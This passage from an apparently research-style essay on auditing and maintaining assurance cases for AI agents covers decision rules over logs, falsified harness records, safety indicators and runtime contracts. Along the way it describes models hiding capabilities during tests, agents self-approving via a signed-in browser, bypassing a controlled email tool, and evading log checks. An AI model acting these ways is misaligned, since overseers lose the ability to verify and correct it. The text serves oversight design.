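It does less for a very capable agent that might attack the safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a developer cannot assume that its controls will hold. The developer can test them with an agent that tries to get around them, but if a capable model conceals its abilities during that test too, the problem of the third premise returns. Where the case still depends on the model's objectives, the entry should be "undecidable", and the missing record is a measurement of those objectives by a method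 shown to work on models built to hide them.

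## Checking the claims against the running agent

Once an agent is in use, an auditor can check a claim against the runtime by applying the agreed decision rule to records of what the agent did in the stated period. For the firm with the email agent, these are the records of emails sent in March. The firm may prefer to offer something it already has instead, such as the agent's configuration file or its trial results.

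A configuration file lists the agent's tools and settings, so it shows what the agent could do. Even if the file switches on an approval step, the agent may have found a way around it, or somebody may have temporarily switched it off. A trial shows what the agent did during the trial, but not what it did at other times. Testers can also miss violations that happen during the trial. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can give a correct and harmless answer after using resources it had no permission to use. Most safety benchmarks score only the answer or the final state, so they would pass that agent.

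### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply the March claim to five situations, labelled A to E, using records they made up for teaching. Policy P-7 requires a person to approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email is sent.

In state A, the auditor has only the configuration. It turns on an approval step but lets the agent email any address, even though the task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor could fairly criticise the missing limit on recipients, but could not tell whether the March claim is true, because the configuration contains no emails.

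State B concerns one email, tx-19. On 4 March at 10:02:11, the authorization server recorded that a signed-in user, Alvarez, had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment hash. Four seconds later, the mail gateway delivered an email to that recipient, and the hash it computed for the attachment matched. The agent's log lists the same grant. These three records, each written by a different system, agree, so this email met P-7. The claim about the whole month still requires a match for every other delivery.

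In state C, the agent emails an attachment, tx-23, to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant that covers it. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the file, but a click in the chat window does not count as a grant. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim.

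In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. No surviving record contains the grant, but it may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

In State E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every integrity check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. Perhaps somebody at the firm used that account too, or the agent's log lost an entry, or the agent sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 covers only what the agent sends, and these records don't show who sent it. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record,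 such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, identifies the sender.

State C settles the March claim by itself, whatever happened to the other emails. Without State C, the claim would be undecidable, and a cynical operator might lose a log to help keep it that way. A separate finding about record-keeping may not do much to deter this. A customer could go further and have the contract count an undecidable verdict as a failure when the operator was responsible for keeping the missing record.

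The third verdict is older than AI agents. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, designed an algorithm to check hospital logs against the American health privacy rule, HIPAA. It marks each basic fact as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the rule as it can, and outputs a "residual policy" of what remains to be checked. The auditor runs it again when more records arrive. For tx-31, the residual policy would be a single condition, that a person had approved a grant for this recipient and this file. The auditor could return to it if somebody found a backup of the server log. Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could settle every basic condition in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses on sending information, and at least 80 per cent of the basic conditions in another 24. Many of the rest depend on human judgement, for example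 on whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.

### The proofs behind the verdicts

Zhao and colleagues also prove that some evidence can never support a claim like the March one. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take.
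- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorization server, are outside its control. They record accurately whatever passes through them.
- The audited party cannot alter or forge the independent records.
- An approval that an independent writer records for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind for its period.

A "world" is one possible history of March, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

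The lemma says that a sound rule must answer "undecidable" whenever the same records fit a world where the claim is true and a world where it is false:

same records in w₁ and w₂, claim true in w₁ and false in w₂ → undecidable in both

This follows because the rule uses only the records, so it gives the same answer in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁. For example, an agent's log might show two emails, each with a valid grant. In w₁, those were the only emails. In w₂, the agent sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor with only this log cannot tell which world is real.

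Under the proposition, one exception is enough to contradict the claim. Suppose the records show an email within the scope of the claim, and the complete grant log has no grant for it. The email was sent in every world that fits the records, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party does not invent actions. A grant for it would appear in the log, which the audited party cannot change. So there was no grant, and the claim is false in all of those worlds.

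Three corollaries give conditions without which no sound rule can return "supported".

The first is about coverage. Suppose that, in every world, the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing the independent records the auditor reads. Then "supported" is never the correct verdict. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, there is another world in which the agent sends the extra email and leaves it out of its log. The auditor sees the same records in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so by the lemma, the correct verdict is "undecidable". An auditor who reads only the agent's log is always in this position.

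The second is about authorization. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email with its recipient and attachment, but the independent records do not show that approval for some email. The approval might be recorded only in the agent's chat window, or the server might have recorded it without the recipient. Then there is a world with the same records in which nobody approved that recipient and attachment, so the lemma applies again. In the model, the audited party is honest only about actions, so it could log an approval that no one gave.

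A log's integrity is separate from its completeness. Signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by an outside party protect only the entries that the agent's team submitted, so they cannot make up for missing coverage. If the agent leaves an email out of the log, the submitted entries don't change, and every signature and checkpoint still verifies.

The mathematics is simple, and the results are only as good as the assumptions. The corollaries give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient, so a firm that meets all three may still lack support for its claims, for instance because some emails can bypass the gateway.

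### Contradiction is cheaper than support

Because the March claim covers every email, one unapproved email contradicts it. Supporting the claim requires matching each email to an approval and showing that there were no other emails. A single authentic record would be enough to support a claim that the agent asked for approval at least once.

Contradicting a claim can be difficult too, as in state C, where the auditor also needed a complete grant log. If P-7 had banned all emails to the press, the gateway's delivery entry would have been enough, once it was clear that the agent was the sender. If the gateway checked for a grant before each delivery and recorded the result, an unapproved email would leave an entry showing that the gateway found no grant.

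Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, found the same asymmetry in software that monitors several machines at once. Their adversary can delay or block reports but cannot forge them. A report that arrives can therefore prove a violation, while a set of clean reports proves little as long as others may be missing. They show that, when the evidence has to come from more than one machine, a monitor cannot have all three of these properties:

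- it never gives a false alarm or a false all-clear
- it never answers "unknown"
- it always answers by its deadline

The proof also compares two histories that look identical to the monitor. It does not apply if reports have a known maximum delay or if the monitor can wait indefinitely. An auditor who checks the March records in May is close to the second case, although waiting does not recover a record the firm has lost.

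In a small experiment, Kekatos and colleagues monitored a group of four robots whose missions a language model had planned. They ran the group without faults, with one report dropped, and with one robot jammed, which gave nine incidents in all. Monitors on the individual robots gave a false all-clear for all nine, because no robot alone held enough evidence. A central monitor that ignored missing reports gave three false all-clears, and the researchers' own protocol gave none. They had designed the protocol for these kinds of fault, so its result is unsurprising. The central monitor's result is more useful, because a firm that collects its logs in one place without checking for gaps has much the same arrangement.

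### What happened when a harness wrote false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, which used 28 falsified logs. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None had one, though three kept an append-only log written by the runtime itself. Language models did most of the reading, and a second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. The survey excluded closed-source products, some of which may do better.

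Dai and colleagues ran their experiment on aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs its harness left out something the model had produced, and in another 14 it added something the model had never produced. The hash chain did not detect any of these 28 changes because the harness computed the chain over whatever it had written. The log outside the harness revealed all of them.

This outside log, called a ledger, sits at two points that the harness has to use. One part records every message between the harness and the model, and the other records which processes start and which files change. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, much as an auditor would compare the agent's log with the mail gateway's.

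The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers knew what they had falsified. Later tests were closer to a real audit, in which the auditor receives one unfamiliar record at a time. On records from runs with a second vendor's model, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions fixed in advance. That number fell to 1 after the researchers extended the exemptions, but this is a generous way to count. They then fixed every rule in advance and ran a third vendor's model. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 clean records. Its check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84, because SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had rejected some of the model's tool calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections.

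Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second log. The best of three AI examiners correctly flagged 49 per cent of altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean ones. Human readers, by majority of three, flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. Most of the readers' evidence came from the harness's own account, and the AI examiners overestimated how much of it other sources confirmed.

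The ledger had weaknesses too. A model given the rules got 35 false entries past the original check by reusing genuine text from the same record, though a one-line change stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. In another test, the harness sent the model the same false information that it wrote in its record, so the ledger of messages contained it too, and only the ledger of processes exposed it. For the email agent, this is a reason to prefer the gateway's record of what left the firm to any record of messages between the model and the harness.

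The experiments covered five harnesses and coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and they did not test whether a person had approved anything. They are good evidence for the corollaries on coverage and integrity, but the corollary on authorization is still supported only by its proof.

### What a stored record can support

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* lists what each kind of record can establish and what somebody has to trust for that to hold. These are the entries that matter most for the email agent:

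| Record or mechanism | What it can support | What it requires people to trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a file | The stored file matches the hash | The software prepares files for hashing in the same way every time | Whether the contents are true |
| Timestamp from an outside service | The hash existed by a certain time | Anyone can check the service independently | When the event itself happened |
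| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The key belongs to the named signer, who has kept it safe | Whether the signer was honest |
| Recorded approval | Somebody recorded a decision under a stated policy | Other evidence establishes the approver's identity, role and authority | Whether the approver understood it |
| Sequence numbers | The records state their order | Someone controls the numbering, and gaps are visible | What caused what |
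| Entry in a log | The event passed through the logger | Nothing can silently bypass the logger | Whether there were other events |
| Check for missing events | Somebody compared the records with a list of expected events | The list does not come from the agent | Events outside the system |
| Audit finding | Somebody assessed certain records against a policy | The policy is current and the auditor read it correctly | Whether the firm obeyed the law |

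An assurance case should treat every entry in the third column as a claim that needs its own evidence. Teams often skip this step. They can produce a signature immediately, but finding out who else has had access to the signing key may take a week of interviews.

For the check for missing events, Brömme suggests a coverage ratio:

C = M ÷ N

N is the number of events that should have happened according to a list drawn up independently of the agent, and M is the number of those events with a valid record. Suppose that, according to the firm's case files, 40 documents should have gone to outside lawyers in March, and the gateway has valid records for 38 of them. C is then 38/40, or 0.95, and somebody should look for the other two. If the firm had drawn up its list from the agent's log, both counts might have left out the missing two, and C would have been 1.

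A more serious limitation for a claim like the March one is that the ratio covers only expected events. An unapproved email to a journalist would not be on anyone's list, so C could equal 1 even in a month when the agent leaked a contract. Brömme says that the ratio does not prove completeness. It can reveal missing records of routine work, which helps to show that the logging was running.

Numbering the events can also reveal that an unexpected one is missing. If each source numbers its events 1, 2, 3 and so on, an auditor who holds numbers 7 and 9 knows that 8 existed. A lost final event leaves no gap, so in the design by Kekatos and colleagues each source also regularly reports the highest number it has used. In one of their tests, dropping these reports saved 24 of every 364 bytes sent but produced false all-clears at 25 of 72 checks. Their protocol also dates its verdicts, so a finding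 of no violation runs up to the latest time for which every source has accounted for its events. An auditor of the March claim could likewise report, for example, that the evidence supports the claim up to noon on 28 March.

The numbers help only if the source reports its own events honestly. An agent can hide an email by not numbering it, and Kekatos and colleagues say that this case needs an independent witness. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, therefore assigns the numbering to separate witness programs at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes, and task delegation.

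### Signed logs, single approvals and privacy

A signed log may not be a complete audit trail, for the reason given in the third corollary, though suppliers often present it as one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents and states that completeness is not one of its goals, because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls its evidence records "complete by construction", since the architecture produces one for every decision. That can be true of decisions that pass through the architecture, but an action that bypasses it leaves no such record.

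A signed log can be enough if every action must pass through the component that writes it and the agent's team does not control that component. The log is then an independent record, and the signature protects it from later changes. Buyers should therefore ask who writes the log before asking how the supplier protects it.

Another objection is that a person should approve each action separately, since batch approval lets people approve actions they haven't looked at. Zhao and colleagues reply that approving actions one by one may encourage people to trust the machine too readily, and that an auditor can still check a grant for a defined batch. A fair amount of evidence supports their first point. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in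 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight, but a harmful request is more likely to get through it.

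Approving actions one at a time can also hide their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information someone needs to judge an action may not be in that action. For example, five emails may each look harmless but together reveal a client's whole negotiating position.

Approval in advance also has problems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that a design in which people wrote permission rules beforehand blocked fewer unwanted actions than one that relied on human approval as the agent worked. Most of the rules (114 of 140) postponed the decision by telling the agent to ask again later, and users approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The study doesn't show that P-7 grants fail, because its rules covered broad categories of consequence, whereas a P-7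 grant names the recipient and the exact files. It does suggest that people are not reliably careful, whether they write rules in advance or approve actions as the agent works.

A sensible firm would probably require individual approval for the few emails that could do serious harm and approve the rest in batches that list every document. Either way, an auditor needs an independent record that ties the approval to the details of the email, because the agent's action can differ from the one a person approved. For example, a hash in the grant would reveal a swapped attachment.

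The privacy objection is stronger, because an independent record gives someone else information about what the agent did. Checking the March claim reveals little, because the gateway has to record only the sending program, the recipient, the time and the hash, not the text or the attachment. But anyone who already has a copy of a document can use the hash to check whether the firm sent it.

At the other extreme, the Hearsay ledger keeps every message to and from the model, and so a copy of almost everything the agent reads. As stored, it was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough. Encryption can reduce the exposure of this data. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and lets the operator disclose individual events to an auditor. However, Brömme's open questions include how outside auditors can verify selected evidence without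 exposing sensitive material.

Checking some claims would reduce privacy more than the claims justify. For example, an auditor would need access to the summaries to check that none identifies a patient, so an operator may reasonably decide to make a narrower claim.

### Where the assumptions fail

The gateway's log covers March only if every external email passes through the gateway. The agent might have access to a second mail service, or it might pass a document to another agent that does. *HANSARD* treats such channels as a remaining assumption, because numbering can reveal gaps only in the channels that somebody watches. In their third set of runs, Dai and colleagues confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The firm could confine its agent in the same way, then test the confinement by spending a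 day trying to get a file out by other routes. Each failed attempt would be evidence about that route only, but it would still be much better evidence than an architecture diagram.

The independent writers may also be less independent than they are in the model. The IT department runs the gateway and the identity team runs the authorization server, but both belong to the firm, and a senior manager could put pressure on both. American security guidance already has controls for this, which *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists as AC-5, on separating duties, and AU-9, on protecting audit information. These controls make tampering harder, but they don't give an outsider a record that the firm cannot alter. Sometimes such a record already exists. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. Such copies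 are useful to the firm's auditor, but they also raise a privacy concern, because another company holds everything the agent sent to the model.

The assumption that an approval from a signed-in account came from its holder is especially unreliable with agents. If the agent can operate a browser in which Alvarez is signed in, it could open the approval page and click the button. Under P-7, grants that an agent obtains for itself do not count, but the server would record this one as Alvarez's, and the auditor would have no reason to doubt it. Approvers should therefore use a device that the agent cannot reach.

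The assumption that the audited party never records an action it did not take is also doubtful. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. In state C, only the agent's own log ties tx-23 to the agent, because the gateway shows just a shared account. An employee who leaked the document could have added the log entry to blame the agent. The verdict "contradicted" would then be wrong, since the March claim concerns only what the agent sent. A gateway that records which program connected to it would close this gap, as it would in state E.

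Finally, the auditor itself needs to be checked. Brömme worries about an AI auditor whose findings pass through the same systems it is supposed to assess, because a compromised auditor could produce a signed and timestamped finding that misrepresents the evidence. Brömme suggests using separate keys, collecting evidence through a separate path, and having people regularly compare a sample of findings with the underlying records, but concedes that more evidence about the audit might just add another layer that needs checking. The problem is fairly mild for the March claim, where the check is a short program that compares three logs. Anyone with access to the logs can rerun it, or write their own version and see whether it finds tx-23.

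## Keeping the case true after deployment

A "supported" verdict on the March claim covers only March. In April, its supplier might replace the model with a newer version. The firm's trial results would then come from an agent it no longer runs, even though nobody at the firm had changed anything.

Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, point out that an agent looks like a spreadsheet to its users but depends on models, data sources, connections and permissions that other people change. They describe an agent that legal department staff at a large aerospace company built for themselves. When it began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how anybody would find out if it stopped working properly, and nobody could answer. The worst failures produce no error message. For example, if the refund agent's copy of the returns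 policy goes out of date, the agent will keep paying refunds under last year's rules.

Some agents can also change themselves. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that writes a small program to send emails, bypassing the email tool its operator controls. They add that most agents in business use today cannot run code this freely. If an agent can, the assumption that every email passes through a particular tool may become false mid-task.

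### Which changes reopen which claims

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes how a single change to a safety case can have a "ripple effect", because its requirements, arguments and evidence depend on one another. It complains that standards demand revision but offer little advice on how to do it. For agents, a practical start is to list the likely changes before launch, together with the claims each one would reopen. Levy and Berger match nine kinds of failure to checks, and the list below adapts several of them to the refund agent:

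| Change | Claims to reopen | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model, or a developer edits its instructions | "The deployed agent is the one we documented"; every claim that relies on trial conversations | Rerun the trials |
| The agent gets a new tool, or a tool's format changes | "Every external action is logged"; claims about the ways in which money can leave | Call each tool and look for the entry in an independent record |
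| The agent gets wider permissions | Claims about what it cannot do | Try the forbidden actions |
| The returns policy changes | Claims that refunds are correct | Ask questions whose answers have changed |
| The approval limit rises from £50 to £80 | The approval claim, from that day on | Check that the payment service and the decision rule use the new limit |
| The shop starts serving business customers | Claims that rely on trials with ordinary shoppers | Run trials with business complaints |
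| The shop changes its payment provider or moves its logs | Claims that the records are complete and independent | Send test payments and look for every entry |
| The payments manager leaves | Claims about who approves refunds and who responds to alarms | Name a successor and test the alarm |

The claim that the payment service rejects unapproved large refunds depends on the service, so a new model does not by itself reopen it. Claims about controls therefore take much less work to maintain than claims about the model's behaviour. But a more capable model may find a way around the service that its predecessor missed, so the shop should repeat its attempts to bypass the control after a major upgrade.

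If each piece of evidence is labelled with the versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy that produced it, a short program can list the claims that a change affects. The program will miss changes that nobody announces, such as customers discovering that they can split one complaint into two. Levy and Berger recommend running checks on a schedule as well as after known changes. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, similarly argue that occasional document-based audits cannot keep up with agents, and that AI auditors should follow cybersecurity in moving from periodic checklists to continuous monitoring.

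### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American standard set out in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires developers to keep testing the safety case against data from the vehicles, using safety performance indicators (SPIs).

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the argument. A measure of how smoothly a car takes corners is useful to its maker but is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses is also not an SPI until someone has worked out how many misses the other sensors can make up for.

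A single accident does not necessarily mean that a system has breached a safety threshold. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that exactly met this rate would still have an 18 per cent chance of at least one incident in its first 20 million kilometres (1 − e^−0.2), so engineers need to look at the whole fleet's record.

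*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines what the UL 4600 standard requires and where it could fail. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count warning signs, such as a backup system switching on unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. It also requires them to store the data with the product version it came from, and to consider at each software update whether the indicators need to change. Agent data also needs to be stored by version, because if the supplier replaces the model midweek, that week's average will mix two different agents and may hide a sharp decline.

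An indicator can only provide evidence against a claim. Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim may be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They propose "meta-SPIs" to catch these gaps. One looks for losses that occurred although no indicator lower in the argument had crossed its threshold. If the shop discovers that a customer has collected £900 in £49 refunds without triggering an alarm, it should deal with the customer and also add an indicator for total refunds per customer.

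### An indicator for the refund agent

The shop could use one lagging and one leading indicator for its approval rule:

| | Lagging | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent pays no refund above £50 without earlier staff approval | The agent asks for approval before trying to pay at least 98.5 per cent of large refunds |
| Measure | Payments above £50 in the payment service's log with no earlier matching approval | Large refunds that the agent first tried to pay without approval, as the payment service recorded them |
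| Threshold | Any | More than 10 |
| Time window | One day | One week, with about 400 large refunds; the count restarts if the model or its instructions change |
| Response | Suspend the refund tool, find the cause and reopen the claim | Send every refund to staff, rerun the trials and reopen the claim |

The lagging threshold follows from the claim, because one unapproved payment would contradict it. The leading threshold is calculated from the trial, in which the agent asked for approval in all 200 conversations. By Tan's calculation, that result supports a failure rate of at most 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the shop should expect 6 failures in 400 large refunds.

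A threshold of 6 would be a poor choice. An agent that failed exactly 1.5 per cent of the time would exceed 6 failures in about two weeks out of five by chance, and staff would soon ignore the alarm. It would exceed 10 in only about one week in 25, but if the failure rate doubled to 3 per cent, this higher threshold would miss the increase in about one week out of three. For a claim about a rate, a breach is strong evidence, but not proof, that the claim is false. The shop has to decide whether false alarms or missed increases are worse, and it should write down its reasons before it has any results.

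The case should also state the planned response from the start. Ratiu and colleagues reconstruct an argument in which the possible responses include slowing the vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They warn that even a well-chosen leading indicator may not give people enough time to respond. An agent can pay several hundred refunds while the payments manager is asleep, so the shop should have software suspend the refund tool, and the manager can investigate in the morning.

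### Cases that update themselves

After an alarm, somebody still has to work out how it affects the rest of the argument. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed making this work part of the safety case. It used an aviation example to set out principles and a lifecycle, and identified what a formal version would need. Denney later told NASA, for *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), that a safety case should be an active document that a team updates as it learns about hazards. He thought it unfair that people saw safety cases as something a team gets approved and then forgets.

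*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk about work at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives a more concrete version. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a wing-mounted camera and a neural network to stay near the centre line. Software checks for problems, such as shadows or a runway junction with no line, and forecasts the chance that the aircraft will stray too far to one side. It then colours the claims in the argument green, orange or red.

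A claim's colour depends on which rule the diagram uses. Under the strict rule, a claim turns red if any claim beneath it is red. Under the permissive rule, it turns red only if none of the other claims beneath it is green. If the claims beneath are all necessary, as in Rushby's form of the argument, only the strict rule makes sense. Under the permissive rule, a broken automatic halt on the factory press would not turn the claim above it red as long as the cage was sound.

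Software also updates the estimated risks. Suppose a harmful event occurred m times in N runs. The estimated probability and the threshold for the next k runs are:

p = m ÷ N and t = k × p

If more than t events then occur, say x of them, the new estimate is:

p′ = (m + x) ÷ (N + k)

Suppose the refund agent skipped the approval step in 10 of its first 2,000 refunds. Then p is 0.005, and the threshold for the next 1,000 refunds is 5. If the agent skips the step 14 times in those 1,000 refunds, p′ is 24 ÷ 3,000, or 0.008. The threshold for the following 1,000 refunds then rises to 8, so the rule becomes more lenient after the agent gets worse.

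This is reasonable for an estimate, which should follow the data, but would be dangerous if nothing else limited the risk. Denney and colleagues therefore compare the resulting risk of an accident with a separate safety target. If the risk exceeds the target, the aircraft should stop operating. If the risk has risen but remains below the target, people must decide whether to accept it or improve the safeguards. The software can recalculate probabilities and recolour claims, but people set the target, choose the model of how accidents happen and decide what to do. Denney and Pai develop the approach further in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which uses Bayesian statistics to combine counts from operation with earlier estimates, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

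*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, which automates more of the work for software that changes its own settings while running. Engineers write a partial assurance case before deployment, leaving gaps for evidence about the settings the software later chooses. At runtime, a controller models the available options, checks them against the requirements, chooses one and adds the results to the case.

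One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that measures the ocean. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. When a sensor slows down or fails, the controller looks for a new speed and combination of sensors that meet both requirements. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle must stop. Their other example is a currency-trading system, which skips the order in the same situation to avoid trading on stale data.

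ENTRUST makes these updates without human involvement, but it assumes that the requirements and the underlying vehicle are correct. If 20 measurements are too few to detect a mine, the controller will keep producing strong evidence that the vehicle meets an inadequate requirement. The method also needs a model of the system that a program can check. Engineers can build one for a few sensors or for the refund agent's permissions, but not for everything a language model might do after reading an email. A harness could use ENTRUST more modestly, to switch between tested sets of permissions rather than update the whole case.

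These ideas are more than a decade old, but *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) still describes practical applications as scarce.

### One medical order through a Runtime Assurance Contract

A dynamic case can turn a claim red while the agent carries on working. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, wants such evidence to determine immediately what the agent may do. His Runtime Assurance Contract has six components:

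C = ⟨B, K, Π, H, E, G⟩

- B, the autonomy boundary, says whether the agent may take an action, needs a review first, or may not take it.
- K, component eligibility, says which model or tool may do which task.
- Π, the transition policy, chooses the next step: for example retry, switch to another component, ask a person, wait, act or stop.
- H, human authority and capacity, names the responsible role and sets its qualifications, deadline and maximum workload.
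- E, the evidence schema, lists what the system must record at every step, including the versions of the rules and components.
- G, the hard gates, are conditions that must all hold before the agent acts.

The permission rule is strict:

permit = (Π chooses "act") AND (every applicable gate returns 1)

A gate that returns "unknown" blocks the action just as a failed one does, and a high confidence score cannot make up for either.

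Zabolotnii follows an agent that is preparing a medication order as far as its request for review. With invented version numbers, and the contract's rules applied to the later steps, the full sequence might be:

1. The agent drafts the order under version 4 of the hospital's rules. Its list of the patient's medicines is out of date, so the context gate fails. Π orders a retry, which uses up one of a limited number.
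2. The agent fetches a fresh list and the gate passes. B requires a review, and a qualified clinician is free to respond before the deadline, so Π sends the order to her.
3. She approves it. The record ties her approval to the exact versions of the order, the medicines list, the rules and the software.
4. Before the order goes out, the hospital adopts version 5 of the rules. The approval lapses, even though the order has not changed.
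5. The system checks the order against version 5 and, if B still requires a review, asks for a new approval. If no clinician can respond in time, the order waits or stops. The system never approves it by default.

If the clinician goes home after step 3 and nothing else changes, her approval remains valid. The fourth step is the most useful for an assurance case, because it prevents an approval under old rules from supporting a claim about new ones. But correcting a typing error in the rules would also cancel every pending approval in the hospital, and Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocking by default can harm people by delaying their care. A hospital could reduce the problem by giving each rule its own version number.

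The contract is a specification, not a deployed system. Zabolotnii tested parts of it on synthetic cases. In 18 short scripted sequences, the full policy chose the expected step every time, while a variant that accepted checks and approvals from before a change chose it in 13. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected steps, so this shows only that the rules about versions make a difference in cases designed to need them. In a second test, on 72 attempts to merge changes into a software project, the contract's decisions matched those of two AI judges every time, but so did those of an ordinary program with the same features. The judges were two sessions of the same model, working from the same written policy.

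### Measurements of two other kinds of contract

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a contract states what must be true before a session starts, what must stay true during it, which actions the agent may take, and how the agent should recover from a breach. Bhardwaj tested software that enforces such contracts, running 1,980 sessions across 200 scenarios and seven models from six suppliers. He works for Accenture, a consultancy, and a patent on the work is pending, so he has a commercial interest in the results.

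Agents with contracts met between 88 and 100 per cent of their hard constraints, and enforcement added less than 10 milliseconds per action. They also detected between 5.2 and 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but this comparison is not very informative because agents without contracts had no means of detecting violations. The 88 per cent figure matters more for an assurance case, because it cannot support a claim that the agent never breaks a given rule.

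Bhardwaj also measures drift, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its contract. If behaviour drifts at rate α and recovers at a faster rate γ, his theorem limits the expected drift to:

D* = α ÷ γ

Halving the drift rate or doubling the recovery rate would therefore halve the limit. In the tests, the limit stayed below 0.27. Models recovered from between 17 and 100 per cent of breaches, so the operator's choice of model matters a great deal. The drift score combines broken rules, a late sign of drift, with changes in the mix of actions, an early one. If the refund agent starts paying refunds after fewer order look-ups, the score could rise before anyone loses money. It could also rise because of an ordinary sale, so a person still has to investigate the cause.

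Levy and Berger's readiness contracts are simpler. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the contract has five conditions: the documents are reachable, test questions return current material, the tools work, the output has the required fields, and the agent has an owner. If any condition fails, nobody should treat the agent as ready, though its next answer may still be correct.

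Levy and Berger's prototype is a customised version of ChatGPT that reads a description of an agent and reports what is missing. In six scenarios it reached the conclusions they had written down beforehand. When the evidence could not show whether a source was current, it answered "unknown" instead of guessing. But six scenarios that they wrote themselves cannot show how many real failures it would catch or how often it would raise false alarms. It also runs continuously only if someone connects it to a scheduler, and Levy and Berger admit that the same changes that break other agents could break it too.

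### Adjusting a case until it passes

Automatic updates are risky because the diagram will always be green if software or a busy manager can raise a threshold whenever the agent breaches it. This could easily happen without any dishonesty. In the NASA example, the threshold rises after a bad run unless a fixed target stops it.

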